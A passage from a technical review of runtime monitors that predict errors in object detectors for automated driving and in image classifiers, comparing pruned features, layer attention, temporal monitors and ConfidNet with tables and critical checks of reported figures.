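where t_p is the value at that percentile. One version stops there. A second, binarisation, replaces each of the k surviving activations with the same number, Σx_i / k. A third multiplies the survivors by exp(Σx_i / Σx′_i). Take the ten activations 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 8, which add up to 30. Pruning 80% of them leaves 6 and 8. Binarisation turns both into 15, and scaling multiplies them by exp(30/14), or about 8.5, giving 51 and 68.

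Binarisation worked badly because the monitor then gave most frames the same label. Plain pruning did better than scaling, although scaling had worked better for out-of-distribution detection. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that this is because Djurisic and colleagues computed a score from the activations, whereas here a network learns from them and benefits from their original scale.

The main result is for BDD, where pruning 75% of the activations reduced the share of missed errors from 24.4% to 10.7%. The results for other pruning levels make this less impressive.

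| Activations pruned (BDD, FCOS) | AUROC | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.779 | 24.4% |
| 70% | 0.800 | 23.1% |
| 75% | 0.810 | 10.7% |
| 80% | 0.797 | 23.7% |
| 85% | 0.807 | 35.2% |
| 90% | 0.801 | 26.1% |

The large drop in missed errors occurs only at 75% pruning. At 70% and 80%, the monitor misses about as many errors as it does without pruning. There is no obvious reason for 75% to be special, so the drop probably reflects where that monitor's threshold happened to fall. The researchers also chose 75% because it had the highest AUROC in these same results. The rise in AUROC is easier to believe because it appears at every level, but it is only 0.02 to 0.03. On KITTI, their preferred level of 90% raised the AUROC from 0.807 to 0.841 but increased the share of missed errors from 36.7% to 49.0%.

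That study took its figures for pooled features from Rahman and colleagues' paper, which used a different detector and set the failure threshold differently. In 2024, Yatbaz and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training all the monitors on the same splits and labels. The table gives the AUROC, with the share of missed errors in brackets.

| Dataset and detector | Pooled statistics | Full maps | Pruned maps |
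|---|---|---|---|
| BDD, FCOS | 0.837 (19.8%) | 0.779 (24.4%) | 0.810 (10.7%) |
| BDD, Faster R-CNN | 0.825 (35.0%) | 0.762 (24.1%) | 0.768 (16.8%) |
| BDD, YOLOv8 | 0.769 (32.1%) | 0.814 (23.2%) | 0.818 (32.6%) |
| KITTI, FCOS | 0.832 (31.6%) | 0.807 (36.7%) | 0.841 (49.0%) |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.840 (43.0%) | 0.815 (37.4%) | 0.830 (35.5%) |
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | 0.901 (20.7%) | 0.856 (30.6%) | 0.920 (8.3%) |

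FCOS and Faster R-CNN both use a ResNet-50 backbone, and the pooled statistics rank errors best in three of their four rows. For YOLOv8, which has a different backbone, the pruned maps rank errors best on both datasets. Pruned maps also miss the fewest errors in four of the six rows, but without the matching false alarm rates it is hard to tell whether they detect errors better or just raise more alarms.

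Losing all information about position seems to do little harm with the ResNet-50 detectors. The error label applies to a whole frame, so the monitor doesn't have to locate a mistake, and a short vector is easier to learn from when there are few error frames. Yatbaz and colleagues also tested a monitor that averages over channels and keeps positions. Its AUROC with the same detectors was between 0.69 and 0.76, always lower than with pooled statistics. This monitor was a cut-down version of a design meant for video, so the direction of the averaging may not be the only reason for its lower scores. Still, the result suggests that knowing which patterns are present is more useful than knowing where something is active.

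Pooled statistics are also much faster to prepare and smaller, at 8 ms per frame and 0.03 MB, compared with 75 ms and 7.9 MB for the pruned maps. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on the other, pooled statistics held up best with the ResNet-50 detectors, but the AUROC was still only between 0.58 and 0.66.

The pruned-map monitor sometimes fails to flag a detector's errors. In one KITTI scene, FCOS and YOLOv8 missed a distant person standing near several correctly detected objects, and the monitor raised no alarm for either detector. In another, Faster R-CNN missed a cyclist and pedestrians in poor light, again without an alarm. A few selected frames cannot show how common this is. The monitor may miss these errors because it depends on the detector's own features. If an object leaves almost no trace in them, the detector cannot find it and the monitor has little to react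 to.

### Earlier layers for LiDAR detectors

The monitors above mostly use the last layer of a camera detector's backbone. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, tested whether the last layer is also the right one to use in a LiDAR detector. A laser scanner returns scattered points, and most of the space around the car contains none. The study used two detectors. PointPillars groups the points into vertical columns arranged in a grid seen from above, and CenterPoint searches a similar grid for the centres of objects.

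The researchers trained monitors on the grid before it entered the backbone, on a middle layer, on the last layer, and on all three joined together. Another monitor used pooled statistics. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed any object in it.

| Monitor input | AUROC: KITTI, PointPillars | AUROC: nuScenes, CenterPoint | CPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled statistics | 0.600 | 0.732 | not reported |
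| Grid before the backbone | 0.842 | 0.920 | 54.3 ms |
| Middle layer | 0.837 | 0.933 | 9.4 ms |
| Last layer | 0.804 | 0.892 | 5.0 ms |
| All three joined | 0.831 | 0.929 | 4.9 ms |

The two earlier inputs beat the last layer by about 0.03 to 0.04 on both datasets. Earlier grids have finer resolution, and a distant pedestrian who returns only a few laser points may no longer be distinguishable after the grid has been shrunk several times. In TRIM, Yatbaz and colleagues later also found that early and middle blocks gave the best signal. The finer grids take more computation, and the one before the backbone takes the most.

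Sparsity also explains why two methods from camera detectors do so badly here. Yatbaz and colleagues found that far fewer than 1% of the activations were non-zero. The percentile used for pruning is therefore zero, so pruning removes nothing. Mean pooling makes even a strong activation almost undetectable, since a 200 × 200 grid with a single activation of 9 and zeros elsewhere has a mean of about 0.0002.

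To join the three grids, the researchers first shrink the larger ones by averaging, which loses some of the fine detail that made the early layers useful. This may be why the joined version doesn't beat the middle layer alone. On nuScenes, it raises false alarms on 13.5% of error-free frames, compared with about 21% for the middle layer, but it misses 13.7% of errors, compared with 9.4%.

In the KITTI result, the monitor's best input is the grid *before* the backbone, when the detector has encoded the points but done little of the processing that locates objects. A monitor that uses this grid has to learn which scenes are hard. In that respect it is closer to ALERT, the general failure predictor from 2014, than to a check on the detector's own processing.

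### Layer Feature Attention, equation by equation

Since the best layer seems to vary, Keser and Knoll's method, Layer Feature Attention (LFA), learns during training how much weight to give each one. LFA is the monitor from the earlier camera-to-alarm example. It starts from the mean-pooled vectors f₁ to f₄ of the four ResNet-50 stages.

The first step brings them to a common length d:

z_ℓ = LN(W_ℓ f_ℓ + b_ℓ).

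Each stage ℓ has its own learned matrix W_ℓ and offset b_ℓ. LN is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the numbers in a vector so that no stage dominates because its activations are larger.

LFA then treats the four vectors as *tokens*, the units that a transformer network processes, and adds a fifth:

Z⁽⁰⁾ = [z_cls, z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄] + [e₀, e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄].

The extra token z_cls starts out the same for every image and collects information from the other tokens. The learned vectors e₀ to e₄ mark which token is which, because attention by itself ignores their order.

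The tokens now exchange information in a transformer block:

Ẑ = Z⁽⁰⁾ + MHSA(LN(Z⁽⁰⁾)), Z⁽¹⁾ = Ẑ + FFN(LN(Ẑ)).

MHSA is multi-head self-attention. In each head, the network computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. For the collecting token, the attention weights are

α = softmax(q_cls Kᵀ / √d_h),

where q_cls is its query, K contains the keys of all five tokens and d_h is the length of a query in one head. Softmax turns the five resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 0 for the collecting token and −2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for the four stages, for example, give weights of 11.2%, 1.5%, 50.3%, 18.5% and 18.5%. The head adds up the five value vectors in these proportions. FFN is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately, and the "+" signs mean that each step adds to the existing tokens instead of replacing them.

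Finally, a two-layer network reads only the collecting token:

ŷ = MLP(LN(Z⁽¹⁾₀)).

The output ŷ contains one score for "no error" and one for "error", and a further softmax turns these into probabilities.

### Where LFA wins and where it loses

Keser and Knoll compared LFA with monitors that used the last layer, the pruned last layer, or the detector's output scores. They tested two detectors, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR, using missed-object labels. These are the results on KITTI.

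| Detector | Monitor input | AUROC | F1 | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | Output scores | 0.854 | 0.886 | 18.1% |
| DETR | Last layer | 0.891 | 0.952 | 5.95% |
| DETR | Last layer, pruned | 0.887 | 0.942 | 5.95% |
| DETR | LFA | 0.912 | 0.876 | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | Output scores | 0.735 | 0.623 | 31.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | Last layer | 0.793 | 0.648 | 19.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Last layer, pruned | 0.772 | 0.585 | 45.6% |
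| Faster R-CNN | LFA | 0.842 | 0.700 | 19.9% |

And these are the results on BDD100K, the full name of BDD:

| Detector | Monitor input | AUROC | F1 | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | Output scores | 0.798 | 0.720 | 41.9% |
| DETR | Last layer | 0.774 | 0.775 | 33.3% |
| DETR | Last layer, pruned | 0.770 | 0.739 | 38.8% |
| DETR | LFA | 0.805 | 0.878 | 13.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Output scores | 0.701 | 0.782 | 16.5% |
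| Faster R-CNN | Last layer | 0.697 | 0.802 | 4.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Last layer, pruned | 0.699 | 0.800 | 6.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | LFA | 0.716 | 0.805 | 3.1% |

LFA has the highest AUROC in all four comparisons. Its clearest advantage over the last-layer monitor is on KITTI with Faster R-CNN, where its AUROC is 0.049 higher and it misses the same share of errors. It does worst relative to that monitor on KITTI with DETR, where it misses 21.0% of error frames compared with the monitor's 5.95%.

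Keser and Knoll's explanation, that error frames are rare here, does not fit their own figures. If F1 refers to the error frames, as their definition suggests, the last-layer monitor's precision is about 96%. For every 100 error frames, it catches 94 and raises fewer than 4 false alarms. If errors were rare, those false alarms would be a tiny fraction of the good frames, and the AUROC could hardly be below 0.93. The reported 0.891 is possible only if error frames make up roughly 60% or more of the test set. A simpler explanation is that LFA's threshold was too high for this detector. Lowering it would catch more errors, but Keser and Knoll do not report how many false alarms that would add.

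On BDD100K, output scores beat last-layer features by 0.024 with DETR and are about level with them with Faster R-CNN. LFA beats output scores by only 0.007 and 0.016, respectively. So internal features helped very little in ranking frames on this larger, more varied dataset. The output-score baseline is somewhat unclear, however, because Keser and Knoll describe it as using only output confidence scores but credit it to Rahman and colleagues' per-frame study, whose main method pools internal features.

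With Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, LFA misses only 3.1% of errors, but its AUROC is 0.716. Again assuming a concave ROC curve, these figures together imply that LFA flags at least 54% of the error-free frames, so a car that slowed down at every alarm would often do so unnecessarily.

### How much the attention adds

To separate the effect of attention from that of using several layers, Keser and Knoll trained two simpler versions on KITTI with Faster R-CNN. One averages the four projected vectors with equal weights, and the other joins them end to end.

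| Version | AUROC | F1 | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned attention | 0.842 | 0.700 | 19.9% |
| Equal weights | 0.820 | 0.700 | 27.8% |
| Joined end to end | 0.821 | 0.703 | 27.5% |

Using several layers with equal weights raises the AUROC from the last-layer monitor's 0.793 to 0.820, and attention adds about 0.02 more, so at least half of LFA's total gain does not depend on attention. This split is uncertain because Keser and Knoll describe the last-layer monitor in one place as reading a pooled vector and in another as processing full maps with a ResNet-18. They test one detector on one dataset with about 1,500 test images and do not report repeated training runs, so some of the 0.02 could be due to chance.

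The paper concludes that attention is essential for reducing missed errors, because the miss rate fell from more than 27% to 19.9%. But F1 hardly changes, so precision must have fallen as recall rose. The miss rates and F1 scores imply a precision of 0.62 with attention and 0.68 without. Per 100 error frames, attention catches about 8 more errors and raises about 15 more false alarms. Lowering the threshold on either simpler version would also have caught more errors and raised more false alarms. The AUROC suggests that attention would keep a small advantage after such an adjustment, though much smaller than the difference in missed errors implies.

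Keser and Knoll also use the attention weights to explain which layers reveal failures. With Faster R-CNN on KITTI, the second stage gets the largest weight, 0.50, and the third and fourth share most of the rest. On BDD100K, the third stage gets 0.67. The first stage gets almost no weight on either dataset. They suggest that BDD100K's varied weather and lighting make the more abstract features of deeper layers more dependable.

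The weights describe part of the computation, but they are weak evidence about where in the backbone the signs of failure are. Each stage takes the previous stage's output as its input, so a high weight on the third stage may reflect information that was already present in the second. The monitor also performs almost as well with equal weights. Removing one stage at a time and retraining would show more directly what each contributes, but Keser and Knoll do not report such a test.

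Pooling may also explain the first stage's low weight. Keser and Knoll argue that early layers contain the fine detail needed for small or half-hidden objects, but LFA averages each channel over the whole image before the attention step. In an early layer that responds to edges, a distant pedestrian's outline is then lost among the edges of buildings, trees and parked cars. In Yatbaz and colleagues' 2024 LiDAR study, the monitors that benefited from early features used full grids, which preserve this detail. TRIM pooled its features and still did best with early and middle blocks, but it kept each channel's maximum, standard deviation and two percentiles as well as the mean.

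## Using a sequence of frames

A detector's output can change between two video frames that look identical. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, shifted the images of COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, by at most one pixel and ran three detectors on every version. For each image, they selected the version that raised the overall score (mAP) most and the version that lowered it most. The gap between the two selections was 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. Picking extremes exaggerates the effect of a typical shift, but the objects in the images were the same. Part of the cause is that some layers shrink their feature grids by keeping only some values, and a small shift changes which values are kept. Blurring the grids before shrinking them cut the gap by about 30%.

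In video, a detector can miss an object for a moment. In *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) looked for objects that a detector found in the frames before and after but missed in between. This happened in a few percent of about 8,000 frames. Motion blur, occlusion or a cluttered background explained 60 to 70% of the cases. Another 20 to 30% had no visible cause and came from *anchors*, the preset boxes that many detectors adjust to fit each object. As an object moves, the best-fitting anchor changes, and the detector's score can drop when that happens.

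A more accurate detector isn't necessarily steadier. In *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024) measured how much each detection's confidence, position, size and heading jitter between consecutive frames, after removing the object's own motion. Across detectors tested on the Waymo driving dataset, they found no evident correlation between steadiness and mAP, a standard measure of accuracy.

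Per-frame error labels fluctuate with the detector's output, since a single missed object can halve a frame's mAP. But missing an object for one frame may have little effect on the car's safety. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found in driving simulations that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. The car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

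A monitor that reads several frames can average out some of this flicker, regardless of frame order. If it also uses the order, it might detect a trend, such as a pedestrian gradually disappearing behind a van or a lens collecting dirt.

### Predicting mAP over ten frames

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, smoothed the monitor's target by having it predict a detector's mAP over a sliding window of ten frames. They argued that per-frame monitoring raises needless alarms because mAP can jump between consecutive frames for irrelevant reasons. They chose the window length by experiment to balance sensitivity and smoothness.

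For each frame, the monitor averages every convolutional layer of the detector's backbone across its channels. This leaves one grid per layer, which shows where the layer is active but not which patterns it found. (Pooling over positions does the reverse.) The monitor stacks the grids from ten frames, so that layer i yields a block F_i with ten channels. It then works through the layers from early to late, combining neighbouring blocks:

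F = f_i(F_i) ⊕ F_{i+1}

Here f_i is a learned convolution that resizes one block to match the next, and ⊕ joins the two. The researchers call the network *cascaded* because of this chain. A final pooling step and a few fully connected layers produce the prediction.

The prediction is one of five classes, each covering 0.2 of the mAP scale. The classes are ordered, and the monitor learns them as four binary decisions about whether the mAP is above 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose its probabilities for "yes" are 0.95, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10. With a cutoff of 0.5, the first two count as "yes", which puts the window in the class from 0.4 to 0.6. If the true class is the highest, predicting the lowest gets all four decisions wrong, while predicting the second highest gets only one wrong. An ordinary five-way classifier does not take into account how far the predicted class is from the true one. Rahman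 and colleagues treat the two lowest classes, below 0.4, as critical.

Smoothing delays the alarm. Suppose the average precision is 0.5 for cars and 1 for the only pedestrian in view, so the window's mAP is 0.75. If the detector then loses the pedestrian permanently, each missed frame lowers the average precision for pedestrians by 0.1 and the mAP by 0.05. The mAP falls below 0.4 only at the eighth missed frame. At ten frames a second, even a monitor that predicts the mAP perfectly would take most of a second to raise the alarm. If the average precision for cars were 1, the mAP would never fall below 0.5, and this monitor would never raise the alarm.

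### One dataset for each stage

Rahman and colleagues trained the detector on one driving dataset, trained the monitor on the detector's mistakes on a second, and tested both on a third. The monitor therefore learned from images that were new to the detector, and the test put both models in unfamiliar conditions. A Faster R-CNN detector trained on KITTI had an mAP of 66.0 on other KITTI images, but 44.8 on BDD and 44.0 on Waymo. The researchers removed objects less than 25 pixels wide or high from all the datasets, so the results leave out many distant pedestrians.

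They compared the cascaded network with two simpler monitors. One used the mean and median confidence, overlap and size of the predicted boxes, following *Failing to Learn*. The other used averaged features from the backbone's last layer. For Faster R-CNN, the table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average number of classes by which a prediction is off.

| Detector trained on | Monitor trained on | Tested on | Cascaded network | Last layer | Box statistics |
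|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD | Waymo | KITTI | 0.181 | 0.375 | 0.409 |
| KITTI | Waymo | BDD | 0.241 | 0.316 | 0.446 |
| BDD | KITTI | Waymo | 0.346 | 0.378 | 0.574 |
| KITTI | BDD | Waymo | 0.302 | 0.317 | 0.538 |

The cascaded network has the lowest error in every row, but its lead over last-layer features varies from 0.015 to 0.194. The two largest leads come when the monitor was trained on Waymo, and the two smallest when it was tested on Waymo. Rahman and colleagues attribute the low error on KITTI to the diversity of BDD and Waymo. With RetinaNet, the lead over last-layer features ranges from 0.051 to 0.143.

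The reported AUROCs suggest a much bigger advantage, 0.860 to 0.929 compared with at most 0.746 for either simpler monitor, but some of the figures can't be right, so it is more believable that the cascaded network does better than that it does better by this much. In the setting of the third row, the cascaded network reportedly catches 95% of the critical windows with a false alarm rate of 6.4%. A ROC curve never falls, so the AUROC must be at least 0.95 × 0.936 = 0.889, yet the paper gives 0.873. The box-statistics monitor also has the same twelve alarm results for RetinaNet as for Faster R-CNN, except that two settings are swapped. In the second and fourth rows, the reported share of wrong class predictions is higher than the mean absolute error, which is impossible if every wrong prediction is off by at least one class.

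All three monitors read ten frames. The comparison therefore supports using many layers, but it cannot show whether using many frames helped.

### TRIM: the same monitor with and without memory

In TRIM, Yatbaz and colleagues ran the missing comparison. The base model is a frozen CenterPoint LiDAR detector, and the error label marks road users that the detector missed in the corridor ahead.

The monitor reads three places in the detector: an early block with 128 channels, a middle block with 256, and the "neck", a later 256-channel stage that enlarges the grids again. For each channel it computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. That makes 5 × (128 + 256 + 256) = 3,200 numbers per frame. It scales the numbers from each place to the same overall length so that no place dominates.

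A learned linear map reduces each frame's numbers to a vector u_t of length 128. The monitor then combines frames with a *causal convolution*, which uses only the present and the past:

c_t = W₀u_t + W₁u_{t−1} + W₂u_{t−2} + W₃u_{t−3} + W₄u_{t−4} + b

The matrices W₀ to W₄ are the same at every moment, so the network learns one pattern of change and checks for it throughout the recording. Two such layers stacked together can reach back over nine frames. A last layer turns the result into a probability of error. This part of the monitor takes about 0.16 ms on an ordinary processor.

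The nuScenes recordings have annotations twice a second, and the 150 test scenes contain 6,019 frames. The researchers used 140 of the 700 training scenes to choose the monitor's settings and the rest to train it. They trained each learned monitor three times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Low detection confidence | 0.436 | 0.957 |
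| Low detection confidence, averaged over four frames | 0.423 | 0.959 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.617 | 0.874 |
| Early and middle blocks, one frame | 0.686 | 0.818 |
| Early and middle blocks, four frames | 0.704 | 0.759 |
| All three places, one frame | 0.679 | 0.826 |
| All three places, four frames | 0.692 | 0.827 |

The nearest-neighbour method has no trained weights. Its alarm score is the mean squared distance from a frame's 3,200 numbers to those of the 50 most similar error-free training frames.

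Confidence is probably misleading because crowded frames, which contain more errors, also tend to have a higher maximum confidence score. If each object had a 10% chance of scoring above 0.9, a frame with two objects would have at least one such score 19% of the time, and a frame with twenty objects would have one 88% of the time. Averaging over four frames doesn't help, because the street is just as crowded in all of them.

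The monitors with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.704 differ only in the number of frames, so comparing them gives the cleanest estimate of what memory adds. The gain of 0.018 is small but larger than the variation between training runs, which was about 0.003 for the four-frame monitor. The choice of test scenes adds uncertainty that repeated training does not measure. The four-frame monitor's AUROC was 0.736 on the validation scenes, 0.032 higher than on the test scenes. Both monitors were tested on the same scenes, which cancels some of that variation. Resampling whole scenes and recomputing the difference would show how much remains.

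At its default threshold, the monitor also caught fewer errors with memory than without it. The four-frame version flagged 66% of error frames and 37% of error-free ones, compared with 74% and 47% for the single-frame version.

### How much history, and from which layers

Yatbaz and colleagues varied the length of the window using all three places in the detector.

| Frames | Time from first to last | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% recall |
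|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 0.679 | 0.826 |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 0.694 | 0.798 |
| 4 | 1.5 s | 0.692 | 0.827 |
| 6 | 2.5 s | 0.697 | 0.781 |
| 8 | 3.5 s | 0.697 | 0.774 |

One extra frame brings most of the gain in AUROC. This looks more like the effect of averaging noise than of detecting a trend, because slowly growing occlusion or a deteriorating sensor should become easier to recognise over several seconds. The falling false alarm rate fits a trend somewhat better, although four frames do no better than one on that measure. Shuffling the frames within each window and retraining would help distinguish the two explanations. If the AUROC stayed at about 0.69, the order of the frames would not matter. Yatbaz and colleagues do not report this test.

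The choice of layers made a bigger difference. With four frames, the middle block alone reached 0.694, the early block 0.661 and the neck 0.637. The early and middle blocks together gave the best result, 0.704, and adding the neck lowered it to 0.692. These comparisons use the test scenes. If the layers were chosen based on these results, 0.704 is slightly optimistic because it is the best of seven combinations.

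### Does the monitor see errors coming?

A monitor that warned of a miss before it happened would give the car time to slow down. Yatbaz and colleagues tested whether monitors could do this by training four-frame monitors, again using features from all three places, to predict the error label of a later frame.

| Look-ahead | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame | 0.692 | 0.827 |
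| 0.5 s | 0.697 | 0.799 |
| 1.0 s | 0.690 | 0.803 |
| 1.5 s | 0.687 | 0.822 |
| 2.5 s | 0.668 | 0.871 |

The AUROC hardly drops over a second and a half. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that the signal has some predictive value, but acknowledge that persistent errors may contribute to this result. If the detector misses a cyclist now and still misses them half a second later, a monitor that recognises the current miss is also counted as predicting the later one.

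A LiDAR detector can miss the same object in several consecutive frames. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a car in KITTI that a detector loses for three timesteps in a row, probably because it is far away and black surfaces absorb the laser light. They calculate how this would affect a tracker, a program that links detections over time, that starts with a 99.9% probability that the car exists. The three misses would lower that probability to 11% if the tracker assumed random misses 5% of the time, but only to 87.5% if it allowed for persistent misses.

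*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) models how detections and misses persist over time on nuScenes, the dataset TRIM uses. An object's chance of detection depends on whether the system detected it half a second earlier, as well as on its position and how much of it is visible. If a missed object has a 0.8 probability of staying missed at each step, the average miss lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 frames, or 2.5 seconds.

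A short calculation shows how much persistence could explain. Suppose the monitor's score reflects only whether the *current* frame is an error. Its AUROC for a frame h steps later is then

AUROC_h = 0.5 + ρ_h × (AUROC_0 − 0.5),

where ρ_h is the correlation between the error labels of frames h steps apart. With AUROC_0 = 0.692 and a correlation of 0.6, the result is 0.615. To reach the observed 0.668 at 2.5 seconds, the correlation would have to be 0.875. Given that about 15% of frames are errors, nearly nine in ten error frames would also need to have been errors 2.5 seconds earlier. That seems too many for a moving car, though anyone with the error labels could check.

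A more likely explanation for the rest is that scenes change slowly. A busy street is usually still busy 2.5 seconds later, and busy frames contain more errors. A monitor that mainly measures how crowded the street is would therefore predict later errors almost as well as current ones, even if it detected no sign that a particular miss was coming.

To separate early warning from both kinds of persistence, researchers could test the monitor only on frames where the detector has missed nothing for, say, the last two seconds. A frame would count as positive if a miss began within the next second and negative if none began for several seconds. The rule "an error now means an error later" would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these frames, because none of them contains an error. Comparing each positive frame only with negative frames from the same scene would remove most of the advantage a monitor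 gets from recognising busy streets. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 would then be evidence that the monitor can warn of misses before they begin.

Such a test should also follow individual objects. The detector's internal features might change gradually when it finds a pedestrian and then loses them behind a van, whereas a car that enters the corridor undetected may give no warning. There would be few cases. If the 918 error frames in TRIM's test set come in runs of four, they contain only about 230 onsets. Yatbaz and colleagues list event onsets as future work.

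Work on robot arms offers a partial model for this experiment. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) monitored networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They defined the onset of a failure as the earlier of two times: the last time the robot dropped the object, and the point by which most successful attempts had reached a stage that the failed one never reached. On one network, their monitor's median alarm came 10 steps after the onset, compared with 25 for a monitor that used all the activations.

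They also tested a rule that ignores the network and raises an alarm once an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. It raised the alarm 49 to 158 steps after the onset, compared with 10 to 28 for their monitor. Memory helped more here than in TRIM. Removing the running averages and a measure of how often features switched on and off lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.13 on two groups of tasks. Memory may have helped more because the label describes the whole attempt, so earlier steps bear directly on it.

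Ahmed and colleagues do not count alarms before a failure begins as successes. They take a low share of these early alarms, 7 to 21% for one version of their monitor, as a sign that the monitor responds to the failure itself rather than to incidental differences between attempts. In driving, too, an alarm before a miss may be a coincidence. Early alarms are evidence of prediction only if they are more frequent before misses than in similar driving where no miss follows.

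## Trained error predictors for image classifiers

A classifier's errors are simpler to define than a detector's, but a trained monitor is only useful if it finds them better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) does. MSP is a reliability score that the classifier already produces with every answer.

### Why wrong answers get high probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes a score z_k, called a *logit*, for each class k. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

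p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training minimises −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. Even after the network gets a training image right, this loss keeps falling as the logits grow. Suppose three classes have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and the first class is correct. Its probability is 0.867 and the loss is 0.143. Doubling the logits raises the probability to 0.982 and cuts the loss to 0.018. A large network gets nearly all its training images right, so training favours large logits. On a new image where the first class is wrong, the same doubled logits still give it a probability of 0.982.

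When the classifier makes a mistake, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the wrong class it predicted, and a low probability for the correct class may hardly affect the MSP.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which established maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the standard baseline, shows that MSP can be high on errors but is still useful because it can rank them below right answers. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) shows how much room this leaves for improvement. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, MSP had an AUROC of 0.915, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the right answers also accepted 47.5% of the wrong ones.

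Making the probabilities less extreme does little to help a monitor catch errors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that the usual calibration methods rescale confidence scores but rarely change their order. A monitor has to rank the answers differently to catch more errors at the same false alarm rate, and they found that scores that use richer features could do this.

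### ConfidNet and the true class probability

ConfidNet, the monitor that Corbière and colleagues built, predicts the probability that the classifier gave to the *correct* class. For an image x with correct class y*, this *true class probability* (TCP) is

TCP(x, y*) = p_{y*}(x).

For a right answer, TCP equals MSP. For a wrong one it is lower, because some other class had the highest probability. With K classes, two guarantees follow:

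- If TCP is above 1/2, the answer is right. The other classes share less than 1/2 between them, so none of them can have a higher probability.
- If TCP is below 1/K, the answer is wrong. The K probabilities add up to 1, so their average is 1/K, and if the correct class is below average, another class must be above it.

When the TCP is between these values, whether the answer is right depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes. With ten classes and a TCP of 0.4, the answer is wrong if another class has 0.5, but right if the other nine have about 0.067 each. Corbière and colleagues report that the TCP values of right and wrong answers overlapped very little in practice.

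These guarantees have limited practical use because computing TCP requires the correct label, and anyone who has the label can check the answer directly. ConfidNet uses TCP only as a training target, and the guarantees do not extend to its estimate of TCP.

Training has three stages. The researchers first train the classifier as usual and freeze it. They then attach a head of five fully connected layers to the classifier's penultimate layer. The head outputs a number ĉ between 0 and 1, and training minimises its mean squared error:

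(1/N) Σ_i (ĉ(x_i) − TCP(x_i, y_i*))²

ConfidNet's final training stage copies the classifier's feature-extracting layers and fine-tunes the copy together with the head, while the original still produces the labels. ConfidNet then reads features from this slightly altered copy rather than from the classifier itself, so both versions have to process every image. Fine-tuning raised the AUPRC from 0.439 to 0.459 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 0.727 to 0.737 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. Most of the benefit was therefore available from the frozen features. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), an extended version of the work, reports that a deeper head made no difference.

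An image's features help ConfidNet outperform MSP only if they reveal where the classifier's probabilities are wrong. Suppose that, given the features, the correct label is class k with probability q_k, while the classifier assigns that class probability p_k. The estimate of TCP with the lowest expected squared error is then Σ q_k p_k. If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, q_k equals p_k and the best estimate is Σ p_k², which can be computed from the softmax output alone. With two classes, this estimate ranks images in the same order as MSP.

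### Few errors to learn from

Monitors usually learn from images that are new to the base model, but ConfidNet learns from the classifier's own training images. When Corbière and colleagues instead held back 10% of the data for the monitor, AUPRC fell in five of six settings. The largest drop, from 0.573 to 0.334, was for a small network on MNIST. When a classifier is nearly always right, a small held-out set contains few mistakes for the monitor to learn from.

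CIFAR-100 was the exception, with a slight gain of 0.002. On that dataset, the classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of the held-out ones. A held-out tenth of the 50,000 images therefore contains about 1,700 errors, almost as many as the roughly 2,000 in the other nine tenths. The benefit of new images may depend on whether they include enough errors.

The shortage of errors is also a reason to train the monitor on TCP rather than a plain right/wrong label. TCP reflects how narrowly or clearly the classifier was right or wrong, so the monitor also learns from images the classifier got right. Replacing TCP with a right/wrong target lowered the AUPRC from 0.499 to 0.480 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.505 to 0.490 on CamVid, a set of street scenes for pixel-by-pixel labelling.

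### ConfidNet's results and later tests

Besides MSP, the main comparison included Monte Carlo dropout and Trust Score. Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier several times with random units switched off and measures the entropy of the averaged probabilities. Trust Score compares an image's distances to training examples of different classes. The table gives the AUPRC for finding errors.

| Dataset and classifier | MSP | Monte Carlo dropout | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
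|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.377 | 0.382 | 0.522 | 0.574 |
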